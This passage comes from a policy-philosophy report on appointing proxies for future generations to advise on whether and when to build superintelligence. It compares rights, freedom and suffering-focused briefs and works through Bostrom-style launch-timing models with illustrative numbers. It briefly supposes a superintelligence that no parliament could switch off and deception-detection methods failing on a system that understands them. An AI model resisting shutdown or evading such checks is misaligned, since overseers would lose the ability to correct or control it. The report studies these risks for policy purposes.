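because people who hold the power to decide can give it away, while people who lack it may have no means of getting it back. The reply has a gap, though. If the people of 2150 give the power away for good, they also take it from the people of 2200.

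### Whether a proxy only repeats its appointers' views

Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, like Karnein, warn that proxies may use the unborn as cover for their own agenda, since they have no constituents to contradict them and it is very uncertain what later people will want. Baumann sums up the problem as "who's to judge?" A president who wants to beat China could appoint a proxy who reports that unborn Americans need superintelligence first, while a government elected on a promise to ban it could appoint one who reports that they dread it.

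Setälä (2024) explains in *The Politics of Non‐Existence* that nurses can correct a politician who misdescribes what they want, but unborn people cannot. This leaves room for claims on their behalf that are ill-informed, biased or opportunistic. People have invoked posterity for harmless aims, such as a habitable planet, and for ugly ones, such as the return of an empire.

One defence is to give the trustee a narrow mandate. If it may speak only about whether later citizens will keep control of their decisions, listeners will notice when it talks about stock prices. But a narrow mandate leaves out things later people will care about, such as cures for their diseases, and whoever drafts it can still decide much of the outcome in advance.

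Published reasons are another defence. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes accountability through punishment from accountability through explaining what one has done and why. Where punishment works badly, she recommends carefully choosing a representative who already wants what the represented want, and then requiring explanations. Her example of one-way explanation is the written opinions of the US Supreme Court. A proxy for the unborn could publish the probabilities it assumed, the harms it counted and the evidence that would change its mind. Living critics could then check its facts and consistency, but not whether later people would agree.

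Setälä prefers several representatives of future generations, who would argue in a forum of randomly selected citizens that also hears from experts. These representatives would have a motive to expose each other's weak claims. This works only if different bodies appoint them, since a government that picked all of them could stage the disagreement. Competition also doesn't prevent what Setälä calls negligence, where living people understand the interests of the unborn but ignore them.

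Even a careful proxy can represent future people only as well as its instructions allow. The most familiar instruction is to promote future people's total welfare, which requires counting possible lives. A government could instead tell a proxy to protect their rights, preserve their freedom to choose, or prevent their extreme suffering.

### A brief to protect rights or a decent minimum

The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) are the fullest statement of a brief to protect future generations' rights. They state that human rights law "does not limit itself to present generations". They are a group of experts' account of what existing law implies, not a treaty. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* lists the unpredictable consequences of rapid AI development among the threats that make obligations to future generations urgent.

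FLAC's *Signatories Adopt the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* summarises the provision most relevant to superintelligence, which requires states to take preventive action where there are reasonable grounds for concern that someone, including a private company, will harm future generations' rights. The party suspected of creating the harm bears the burden of proof.

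A proxy with this brief would oppose building superintelligence soon, because warnings such as Geoffrey Hinton's are reasonable grounds for concern and no developer has shown that they are mistaken. It would accept a launch on conditions, since a burden of proof is a condition. It would also accept a delay, at least while someone was using the time to gather the missing proof.

Neither this brief nor a minimum standard for quality of life gives a proxy grounds to object to extinction on behalf of the unborn, so a careful drafter would separately require the proxy to oppose extinction.

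Permanent refusal to build superintelligence is harder to judge. Someone who reads the brief as a duty not to impose harm will find refusal the safest option, since a government that declines to build superintelligence has not injured anybody. But the Maastricht Principles also oblige states to fulfil the rights of future generations, which means providing things as well as avoiding harm. The main UN covenant on economic and social rights recognises a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. If a ban prevented superintelligence from curing malaria, a child who dies of malaria in 2070 may have been denied something she was owed.

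Whether she was owed the cure depends on how we set the minimum. If a decent life means what her own society can provide, the ban has denied her nothing, because the cure does not exist. If it means what her society could have provided had earlier people chosen differently, the ban has denied her a great deal, but so has every cancelled research project. The first standard seems more workable, but it has the uncomfortable implication that a generation could lower what it owes its successors by refusing to learn how to provide more.

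The burden of proof can also work against a ban. Suppose enforcing one required inspectors in every data centre and permanent surveillance of computer scientists. That would give reasonable grounds for concern about later people's privacy and freedom of inquiry, and the government that imposed the ban would be the party suspected of causing the harm. Both sides could demand that the other prove its case, and the brief has no rule for cases where neither can.

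### A brief to protect the freedom to choose

The philosopher William MacAskill has made the most detailed case for keeping later people's options open. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, that their descendants have found them obviously wrong, and that we should expect to be wrong too. He therefore recommends aiming for a waystation, a society that is safe, capable and able to change its mind, from which later people can work out where to go. He compares this to a teenager who has no idea what career she wants but knows that an education will keep her options open.

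MacAskill applies the idea to the arrival of superintelligence in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He proposes preventing autocracy, postponing decisions about who owns space, slowing the period when AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and making new laws and institutions explicitly temporary. A law might expire after 20 years unless a later legislature renewed it, much as Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. It might instead expire after computers had done a set amount of work, in case AI compressed a century of change into a few years. MacAskill warns that he has not vetted these ideas deeply and that some may prove misguided.

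A proxy with this brief would strongly oppose a hurried launch, because it could cause extinction, which closes every option. MacAskill also thinks that whoever controls superintelligence might grow into something like a world government, able to bind people indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that the lock-in of values, institutions and power deserves attention alongside survival. The proxy would have to oppose even a lock-in that its appointers admired. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* imagines descendants who decide that the best life is spent in a simulation with an artificial companion, and asks what right we have to prevent it. A conscientious freedom proxy would have to defend that option to people who found it horrible.

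One version of this brief nonetheless permits somebody to act fast. Nate Soares, in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, expects that a small group may have to use advanced AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world with it. He says the group should then decide nothing lasting and leave the shape of the future to a process that allows for moral growth. If his forecast is right, waiting for worldwide agreement could close more options than acting. But later people would then depend on the group choosing to give up power, and Soares's evidence that it would is little more than the good intentions of the researchers he knows.

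A proxy told to protect future generations' freedom would object first that a permanent ban closes one option for good. It would also worry about who enforces the ban. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a central power strong enough to keep the world from changing while humanity reflects might itself lock in values. Hanson thinks MacAskill overlooks this risk, but MacAskill raises a similar concern in a later essay, where he warns that plans for a single project to lead AI development could create one extremely powerful entity.

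An open-ended pause could rule out the same option as a ban, despite seeming more modest, if nobody ever had to vote on it again. MacAskill's expiry dates are meant to prevent this. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements, opened talks on permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join.

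Expiry dates work less well for a pause on something irreversible. If a tax law lapses because a legislature is deadlocked, the next legislature can pass it again, but if a pause on superintelligence lapses the same way, a company could launch before anyone restored it. A freedom proxy should therefore ask for a date on which legislators must vote, with short automatic extensions until they do. Those extensions could become routine, so the proxy would want to limit them, but any limit brings back the danger of a launch without a vote.

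The brief also doesn't specify how to count options. A successful launch would give later people many choices they would otherwise lack, and MacAskill lists abundance and technological capability among the things any society would want. But the launch would also take away the choice of living in a world that had never had superintelligence. A proxy who counted that loss would never approve a launch, however safe. Thompson's version avoids this result by having the proxy consider only whether later citizens can still govern themselves.

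### A brief to prevent extreme suffering

Some ethicists hold that we have no duty to create happy lives but do have a duty not to create miserable ones. Many parents agree that a couple who choose to have no children wrong nobody, but that a couple who knowingly conceive a child whose short life will contain only agony do something terrible. On this view, decisions about superintelligence should depend on how many miserable descendants would result, not how many happy ones.

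Suppose a successful launch would lead to a trillion lives, one in a thousand of them miserable, and a permanent ban would lead to 20 billion lives, one in a hundred of them miserable. The launch would produce a billion miserable lives and the ban 200 million. A proxy who held the strict view would choose the ban, although any given person would be ten times less likely to have a miserable life after the launch. If the proxy instead let 100 happy lives make up for one miserable life, it would choose the launch by a wide margin. Two proxies who both described themselves as focused on suffering could therefore give opposite advice.

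Like the rights brief, a brief based strictly on reducing suffering gives a proxy no reason to oppose extinction on behalf of the unborn. The proxy might even prefer an empty future to survival. Most people who prioritise reducing suffering also accept duties not to kill and to respect what others want, but those duties do not follow from the aim of reducing suffering, so a brief would have to state them.

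Baumann, who focuses on suffering, thinks that representing future generations is probably worthwhile but worries about what they might do with more power. Economic and technical progress made factory farming possible, so later people with more resources might cause more suffering. He adds that a political system can realistically represent only future agents, who may neglect animals and digital minds. A spokesperson told to prevent suffering would therefore want conditions on any launch, above all limits on creating minds that could suffer, and would support a delay if people used it to work out those limits.

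A proxy told to prevent suffering would be more torn about permanently refusing to build superintelligence. A ban would rule out vast numbers of suffering digital minds, but it would leave today's diseases, poverty and slaughterhouses to whatever slower remedies people found. The proxy's answer depends on whether it guards against the worst outcome or tries to reduce expected suffering. The second aim requires an estimate of how a superintelligent civilisation would treat its weakest members, and nobody has a reliable one.

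This brief also conflicts with the freedom brief. A commenter on Soares's essay found the conflict painful, because leaving later people free includes leaving them free to torture. The best thing a suffering proxy could ask for is a worldwide, unbreakable ban on torture, which would be a lock-in.

### Two proxies advise on a twenty-year delay

Suppose a government in 2030 is considering delaying superintelligence until 2050 and appoints two proxies who differ only in their brief. Both swear to speak for everyone born after the decision, whoever they turn out to be. The rights proxy must protect these people from serious violations of their rights, and the freedom proxy must keep their options open.

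Both receive the same estimates, which are invented for the example:

- A launch in 2030 has a 4% chance of causing extinction and a 6% chance of leaving people under a tyranny they can never remove.
- Twenty years of safety research would halve both figures, to 2% and 3%.
- Background risk, the chance of existential catastrophe from other causes, is 0.1% a year, or about 2% over the delay.
- There is a 4% chance that the agency enforcing the delay becomes so entrenched that nobody can ever lift it.

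The rights proxy supports the delay because it cuts the chance of tyranny from 6% to about 3%, or the chance of tyranny or extinction from 10% to about 5%. The proxy need not count the background risk against the delay, because the delay does not create that risk. Even if the proxy did count it, the total would be about 7%, still below 10%. The proxy has little objection to an entrenched agency, as long as people living under the ban still have food, courts and elections.

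The freedom proxy counts every way in which later people could lose control of their future. A launch in 2030 carries a 10% risk of such a loss. If the world waits and launches in 2050, the chance of avoiding every such loss is 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 89.4%, so the risk is 10.6% and the proxy narrowly opposes the delay. It would support waiting if the agency's mandate expired in 2050 unless legislators renewed it, and if that cut the chance of entrenchment from 4% to 1%, because the risk would then be about 7.8%.

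Given the same facts and the same constituents, one proxy says yes and the other says no, but changing the agency's legal terms brings them into agreement. Much of this depends on the numbers. For example, if safety research cut the launch risk to 1% instead of 5%, the freedom proxy would support even the version without an expiry date.

The rights proxy might not support the delay after all. At today's birth rate, about 2.6 billion children would be born during it. If one in 200 died of an illness that a successful superintelligence would have cured, 13 million would die. A rights proxy who thinks the brief forbids only imposing harm can regard these deaths as a tragedy that the delay did not cause. One who thinks later people are owed the cure has to weigh the deaths against a lower risk of tyranny for everyone, and a list of rights gives no way to decide how many deaths would be justified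 by reducing that risk by one percentage point.

The two proxies would probably disagree again in 2050. If the launch risk were still 5%, the rights proxy would ask for an extension because nobody had met the burden of proof. The freedom proxy would want the people of 2050 to decide, subject to the interests of those born after them, who could not undo a launch.

They might disagree most sharply over a superintelligence that reliably protected everybody's rights, including the right to elect a parliament, but that no parliament could ever switch off or replace. The rights proxy could approve the launch, but the freedom proxy would have to oppose it.

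## What a count of future lives says about speed, delay and refusal

A proxy told to promote the total welfare of everyone who might ever live has to estimate how many lives each option makes possible, and with what probability, then choose the option with the largest expected total. Delay seems to lose many lives, because a flourishing civilisation that starts late misses those it would have held in the meantime, but extinction loses all future lives.

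### What a delay costs and what a catastrophe costs

The best-known attempt at this count is *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, holds about ten trillion stars. He estimates that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. On these figures, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives a century, so each second of delay in settling it loses about 10²⁹ possible lives. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he instead assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion possible lives a second.

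Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though the number of future lives at stake seems to make speed more important than almost anything else. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could shift the date of space settlement by only years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose 1% of it, and raising the chance of arriving at all by one percentage point would gain at least as much. Bostrom therefore claims that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

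That exchange rate is correct only if the percentage point is net of the other existential risks people face during the delay. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers together carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting cancels a one-point gain. One point of safety may therefore justify only ten years' delay in building superintelligence, and the decision depends far more on the dangers people face in the meantime than on the number of stars.

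Bostrom also assumes that the future lives would be worth living, reasoning that any civilisation able to settle a supercluster could provide at least tolerable conditions. A proxy who feared mass suffering among digital minds would not accept this assumption.

### The same sum for people now alive

Bostrom noticed in 2003 that the person-affecting view leads to a different answer. Because of the non-identity problem, this view mostly leaves out people who do not exist yet, so extinction is bad mainly because it cuts short the lives of people now alive. He put that loss at about 40 years for each of some six billion people, a terrible disaster but comparable in scale with poverty or disease. Living people also have a strong interest in advanced technology arriving before they die if it might let some of them survive for an extremely long time.

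In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because about 170,000 people already die every day.

He takes the average living person to have 40 years left, which is a world life expectancy of roughly 73 minus a median age a little over 30. He then supposes that superintelligence would bring medicine that holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate a person can expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise succeeds, it lengthens expected life when

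(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone passes this test, with 140 expected years of life against 40 without it. The threshold depends heavily on how much life superintelligence would add. If it raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold would fall to a 33% chance of killing everyone.

The test compares launching at once with never launching. Bostrom then lets the launch wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some of the people who would have benefited die. Rearranging the formula in his appendix, the living should launch once launch risk has fallen to

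(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the yearly rate at which launch risk falls. His assumptions give these delays:

| Launch risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch now | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
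| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress can both favour an early launch, since research that achieves little isn't worth waiting for and research that achieves a lot doesn't take long. The risk at launch can still be high. Someone who starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone and cuts the remaining risk by 5% each year launches after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%.

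The formula gives everyone the same 2.5% risk of dying each year, which makes short delays look deadlier than they are. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, under 0.8% of the world's population. The rate is low because so many people are young, and it will rise as they age. If launch risk falls 5% a year, the threshold starts at about 12% with the actual death rate, rather than 32%. So "launch now" in the 20% row should probably be a wait of several years, though less than ten.

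In Bostrom's analysis, discounting future life-years at 3% a year lowers the 32% threshold to about 23%, so people wait longer. If life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life sooner. People also become more cautious if they value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. The old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

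His most useful refinement separates the years before anyone can build the system from the period between building it and deploying it widely. Researchers can study a finished system directly, so he expects a burst of safety progress at that point and then diminishing returns. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because the best pause often comes after the system exists and lasts a few months or a few years.

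He also models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true launch risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass each test 80% of the time, so a few passes would not show that it was safe. The tests would more reliably expose a system with a 90% risk.

Bostrom acknowledges that his paper leaves out digital minds and everybody who is not yet alive, and that its models do not by themselves support any policy. He adds that nobody can simply set a launch date, and that a pause could backfire. Development might move to military programmes or to the least cooperative states. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended.

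### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is startled that Bostrom's paper focuses on living people, since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to the far future. He calls the passage that sets future generations aside "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown it as a mere exercise. Bostrom's paper gives cases where launching is best at a 95% risk of doom. In the simplest model, this happens when safety research makes no progress, because waiting then gains nothing and 95% is still below the 97% cutoff.

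Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Häggström thinks is probably too much to ask, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of annihilation in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

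A majority of living people could still vote to risk everyone else's future. If voters followed the table's calculation of their interests, they would approve a launch with a 20% risk. But if Häggström is right about what people want, they are much more cautious than that calculation implies, partly because they care about what happens after they die. The conflict between living and future people would then be smaller in practice than Bostrom's figures imply.

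In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied to similar complaints that he would not, all things considered, endorse the person-affecting stance. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that it makes sense to work out the implications of each component separately. He also argued that governments come closer to benefiting existing citizens than to benefiting all possible people equally, and spend far more on the present population than on nuclear waste or climate change. He said the 97% figure shows only where life expectancy stops rising, not that such a risk is acceptable.

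This is a fair defence of a philosophical method but a weaker one of the surgery comparison, which the paper's abstract states unconditionally. Unlike a launch that kills everyone, a patient's death in surgery usually leaves other people alive. Governments do plan for people not yet born, even if they plan badly, and few politicians would be indifferent to extinction even if everyone alive had first lived out a pleasant life.

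### When a proxy for the unborn would launch

Bostrom left the timing question for future generations to later work. A small model, similar in structure to a 2021 model by Binder that Bostrom summarises in a footnote, gives a rough answer. The numbers below were calculated for this report from invented inputs and are not published estimates.

Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, and that this risk falls each year by a fraction *g* = 5% of its current value. Until someone launches, humanity faces a background risk of *h* a year from everything else. Suppose too that a successful launch ends the background risk, and that the proxy cares only about the chance that humanity survives in the long run.

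If launch risk is currently *p*, waiting another year lowers it by *g* × *p*. The wait also exposes humanity to the background risk *h*, which matters only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is *h* × (1 − *p*). The proxy should wait while the gain exceeds the cost. The two are equal, and the proxy should launch, when

*p* = *h* / (*g* + *h*).

| Background risk per year | Same risk over a century | Launch when launch risk reaches | Wait | Chance of long-run survival |
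|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.0% | 46 years | 93.6% |
| 0.3% | 26% | 5.7% | 25 years | 87.5% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 9.1% | 16 years | 84.0% |
| 1% | 63% | 16.7% | 4 years | 80.3% |
| 1.25% or more | at least 71% | 20% or more | none | 80.0% |

In the last column, the chance of survival after an immediate launch is always 80%. The best delay raises that chance by almost 14 points at a background risk of 0.1%, but by only a third of a point at 1%. To favor launching now, the proxy would have to believe that, without superintelligence, the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century is at least 71%.

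The 20% starting figure is on the high side. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses 15% for a catastrophe during the transition to superintelligence, and reports that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%. With a background risk of 0.1%, the wait would be 41 years if launch risk starts at 15% and 19 years if it starts at 5%. For someone who thinks a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the wait would be 65 years.

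Misjudging the best launch date does little harm if the mistake is to wait too long. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, launching after 60 years gives a 93.2% chance of survival, only slightly below the best possible, and launching after a century still gives 90.4%. Launching after 20 years gives 90.8%, so most of the benefit of waiting comes early. A delay would have to last about 220 years to do worse than launching today. At a background risk of 1% a year, it would have to last only about eight.

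### How far the living and the unborn disagree

In the model, people now alive would accept a launch risk of up to about 32% if their yearly death rate were 1/40. Launch risk starts at 20%, so they would launch at once, or within several years at the actual death rate. At the lowest background risk in the table, their descendants would prefer them to wait 46 years.

The two groups face the same launch risk and the same safety progress, but they lose different things by waiting. For the living, every death before the launch is a lost chance at a very long life, so they weigh safety progress against a death rate of around 1% or 2% a year. For a proxy concerned with the survival of humanity, a death matters much less if other people carry on, so it weighs safety progress against the 0.1% chance each year that everybody dies.

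Under Bostrom's assumptions, an immediate launch gives each living person an 80% chance of 1,400 more years, or an expected 1,120 years. Waiting 46 years raises humanity's chance of surviving from 80% to 93.6%, but it cuts each living person's expected remaining life to about 460 years, chiefly because most of them would die before the launch. If superintelligence would extend life as much as Bostrom assumes, a proxy for future generations who asks for the wait is asking living people to give up more than half of their expected remaining years.

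If they sacrificed a tenth of their expected remaining years for later generations, that would allow a delay of between seven and eight years, by which time launch risk would have fallen to about 14%. This is a large sacrifice by ordinary political standards, but it would still leave most of the proxy's request unmet.

The gap narrows if ordinary medicine improves. Bostrom argues that if people could expect effective anti-ageing treatments without superintelligence, they could wait much longer for it, since most of them would still be alive at the launch. A government that wanted a long delay might therefore do well to fund ageing research. Bostrom notes that other dangers could also worsen as AI approached human level, which would shorten the best delay for both groups.

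The living and the proxy would still disagree if safety improved quickly once the system existed. Suppose researchers halve the launch risk, from 20% to 10%, in their first year with the finished system, and then go back to reducing it by 5% a year. With a death rate of 1/40, the living would launch after that first year, while the proxy would want to wait another 33 years. Both could accept Bostrom's advice to pause between building the system and deploying it, but they would disagree widely about how long the pause should last.

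Rulers may be more impatient than either group. A government that feared defeat in a nuclear war might treat its own destruction as the catastrophe to avoid and put the chance of it at 1% a year. It would then accept a launch risk of 17%, even if humanity faced a background risk of only 0.1% and ought to accept 2%.

### Why the proxy would oppose a permanent ban

If nobody ever launches and the background risk stays at 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years (1/0.001), and its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Waiting 46 years and then launching gives a 93.6% chance of escaping the background risk altogether. If success meant a future of a million years, this would be worth about 936,000 expected years, and even a reckless launch today would be worth 800,000.

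This has the same form as Bostrom's argument about individual lives, applied to civilisation. Suppose a successful launch cut the background risk only to 0.01% a year, so that humanity could expect to last 10,000 years instead of 1,000. If the proxy had to choose between launching now and never launching, the proxy would launch at any risk below 1 − 1,000/10,000, or 90%. This should worry anyone who expects a proxy for future generations always to argue for caution. The same proxy who wants a 46-year delay would accept a terrible gamble if the only alternative were a permanent ban.

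In practice, the choice is rarely between those two. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of a global ban, propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Counting future lives gives little reason to object to their treaty so long as later people can end it. A ban lifted after two centuries would do about as well as an immediate launch, if launch risk had by then fallen almost to zero.

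A delay could also become a ban without anyone choosing one. Bostrom worries that the people in charge of a launch may always be young and healthy enough to benefit personally from waiting. By the time they grow old, a younger group will have replaced them, with its own reasons to wait. The proxy would want to guard against this as well as against haste, though it has less to fear from a few decades of delay than the living do.

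Permanent refusal could be the better option if, among other things, launch risk were extremely high and never fell. In the example where success cuts background risk tenfold, a launch risk stuck above 90% would justify never launching. People who regard doom as almost certain believe we face roughly this situation. If the risk were stuck at 20%, the proxy would have to launch immediately, because waiting would not make the launch any safer.

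Safety gained without superintelligence also weakens the case for launching it. Suppose narrow AI tools, which do one kind of job, cut the background risk to 0.01% a year by helping to design vaccines and detect new pathogens. The proxy's wait would double to 92 years, because each year of waiting would carry much less risk. If such tools made the world as safe as superintelligence could, survival would no longer be a reason to build superintelligence, and it would have to offer better lives or many more of them.

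### Whether safety research keeps its value

The model assumes that launch risk falls by the same proportion in every year of waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how quickly to develop AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be, suggests that it might not, because safety knowledge may lose value as AI systems become more capable. For example, a method for detecting deception in today's models might fail on a system that understands the method. The paper lets the fraction e^(−*d*Δ*F*) of the knowledge survive a capability gain of Δ*F*. When *d* is the natural logarithm of 2, half survives each unit of gain, so an eighth survives a gain of three units.

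A pause long before superintelligence would add less safety than its length suggests, because later development would make much of what researchers had learned outdated. Research done later loses less of its value before superintelligence arrives, and better AI systems can make the researchers more productive. But waiting for those advantages leaves people unprotected against the dangers of systems built in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the best timing depends on how fast knowledge becomes outdated and how fast research improves.

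If an early pause wasted so much work that launch risk fell by only 2.5% a year, then with a background risk of 0.1% a year, the proxy would wait 66 years instead of 46, and the chance of survival would be 90% instead of 93.6%. If launch risk fell by only 0.4% a year, delay would have no value and the proxy would launch at once. When launch risk starts at 20%, waiting improves the chance of survival only if that risk is falling at more than four times the annual background risk. That comparison is more useful to a proxy than a precise date, because people might be able to estimate roughly whether safety research is outpacing other dangers.

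### Growth and the background risk

The background risk is unlikely to stay constant for thousands of years, and economists who study growth and catastrophe have reached different conclusions about which way it would move. Bostrom summarises some of this work. As societies get richer, another car or holiday adds less to a person's life while an extra year of life stays valuable, so people spend more of their income on staying alive. Chad Jones argued in 2016 that this could make it right to restrain economic growth or steer research toward safety. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the same idea to existential risk and suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. If so, faster growth might raise the danger for a while and still improve the odds overall by getting people through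 that period sooner.

In the conference presentation *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk, like the background risk in the model, builds up for as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition. Transition risk, like launch risk, comes from making a change. Speed reduces exposure to state risk but not transition risk, and it raises transition risk if hurrying means less preparation. Growth arguments for haste therefore apply to superintelligence only to the extent that waiting is the main danger.

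Suppose Aschenbrenner is right that wealth makes the world safer even without superintelligence. If the background risk started at 0.1% a year and halved every 50 years, it would total about 7% over all future time. A permanent ban would leave a 93% chance of surviving indefinitely, against about 95% for a launch at the best time, some 60 years from now. The proxy would still prefer the launch, but only by two percentage points, so a modest worry about tyranny or suffering afterward could outweigh the difference. The estimate of only 1,000 more years under a ban comes entirely from assuming that the yearly risk never falls.

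Growth might instead keep the danger high by producing new weapons. A ban on superintelligence would not stop biologists from learning to make worse pathogens. If the background risk rose from 0.1% toward 1%, the case for waiting would weaken quickly.

Jones's 2024 model treats the danger differently. As Bostrom describes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The best running time varies greatly with how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If AI also reduces death rates, the planner accepts much more risk, and Bostrom's tables show a similar effect from counting benefits to people now alive. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden 2024) extends the model to allow a pause for safety work. An August 2025 update to that post reported an error in the code used to calculate its table of best pauses. The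 program had stopped at local optima, and the corrected code found that some pauses were worth making after all. A government would be unwise to base a launch date on any one such table.

### If the danger outlasts the launch

The largest totals in this kind of count come from assuming that humanity will be safe after a successful launch. Suppose instead that it would still face a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe. Its expected future after the launch would then be 1,000 years, and each percentage point of launch risk would mean an expected loss of ten years of civilisation. That is a large loss, but far smaller than the astronomical ones in Bostrom's 2003 paper. Existential risk that stays high forever therefore weakens the case for caring about the long-term future above everything else, because it leaves much less future to protect, even though high risk is often offered as a reason for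 that priority.

Risk that persists after launch also changes the launch date. If success lowers the background risk from *h* to *h*₁ without ending it, the threshold becomes (*h* − *h*₁) / (*g* + *h*). If a successful launch would cut the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, the proxy would wait 60 years. If it would leave the risk at 0.1%, the threshold would be zero and the proxy would never launch for the sake of survival alone.

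A proxy who counts lives and not just years of survival would probably still launch. If a superintelligent civilisation were as precarious as ours but held ten times as many people, living equally good lives, the proxy would launch after about 49 years, almost the same date as before. Persistent risk is therefore a strong objection to astronomical totals, but whether it supports permanent refusal depends on whether the proxy values larger populations.

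### Whether arriving sooner gains anything

Bostrom's figure of 10²⁹ lives lost per second of delay assumes that time spent waiting is lost permanently. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows that this depends on what will eventually end humanity. If all progress came a year earlier and an outside event such as the death of the sun set the end date, we would skip one year at today's quality of life and gain another at the much higher quality of the last year. If something we invent caused the end, the end would also come a year earlier, and people would lose a year without gaining another.

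The essay takes no position on which ending is more likely and says it is not arguing against progress. But it undermines the idea that every year of delay must be a loss to future generations. If superintelligence or later inventions would destroy humanity, then reaching superintelligence earlier also brings the end earlier. Delaying superintelligence while safety research continues also differs from slowing everything down, because it changes the order in which people learn things. The essay calls this differential progress and accepts that it could be valuable even if speeding up all progress together were harmful.

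### How much to discount people born later

Economists usually give less weight to benefits that arrive later, partly because people may not live to enjoy them. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates each person's chance of dying from the chance that humanity dies out. A selfish person should discount for both, because either would end their life. A family that cares about its descendants can make up for individual deaths by having children. If its size stays constant, the only risk left to discount for is extinction.

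Their result explains the gap between the two thresholds. Living people who count only themselves use their own mortality, and a proxy for a chain of generations should use the risk that the chain will break. Growiec and Prettner also find that people who come to believe extinction is more likely become more impatient, and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it. Similarly, in the launch model, convincing the proxy that the background risk is 1.25% a year instead of 0.1% changes its choice from a 46-year wait to an immediate launch. A campaigner who exaggerated the danger of pandemics to win money for safety could therefore strengthen the case for launching early.

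Pure time preference, which discounts people simply because they will live later and not because they might never exist, is harder to justify. Utilitarians commonly reject it, as Bostrom noted in 2003, and the essay on advancing progress compares relying on it to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". At 3% a year, a person living a century from now counts for about one twentieth of a person living today, so it makes little sense to ask someone appointed to speak for future people to apply that rate.

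Small discount rates greatly change how long the proxy would wait. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% and life after a successful launch would be vastly better than life now. A pure time preference of 1% a year cuts the proxy's wait from 46 years to two. At 3% the proxy would launch at once, or after three months if life after the launch were only twice as good as now. If life would be no better, only safer, the same 3% would lengthen the wait to 56 years, because the proxy would care less about distant safety and more about not dying soon. A government that wanted an early launch could therefore get its proxy to recommend one by putting an ordinary-looking discount rate into the brief, without disputing any facts about AI.

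## Commissions, ombudspersons and commissioners for future generations

No government has yet asked a representative of future generations whether or when to launch a superintelligence. But governments have appointed such representatives for other purposes since the 1990s, and the offices in Israel, Hungary and Wales have been active enough to leave a record of their work. Israel's commissioner tried to keep later generations' choices open, Hungary's enforced a right to a healthy environment, and the Welsh commissioner protects future generations' ability to meet their own needs. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann 2026), written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes all three offices.

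### Israel's commissioner and the right to more time

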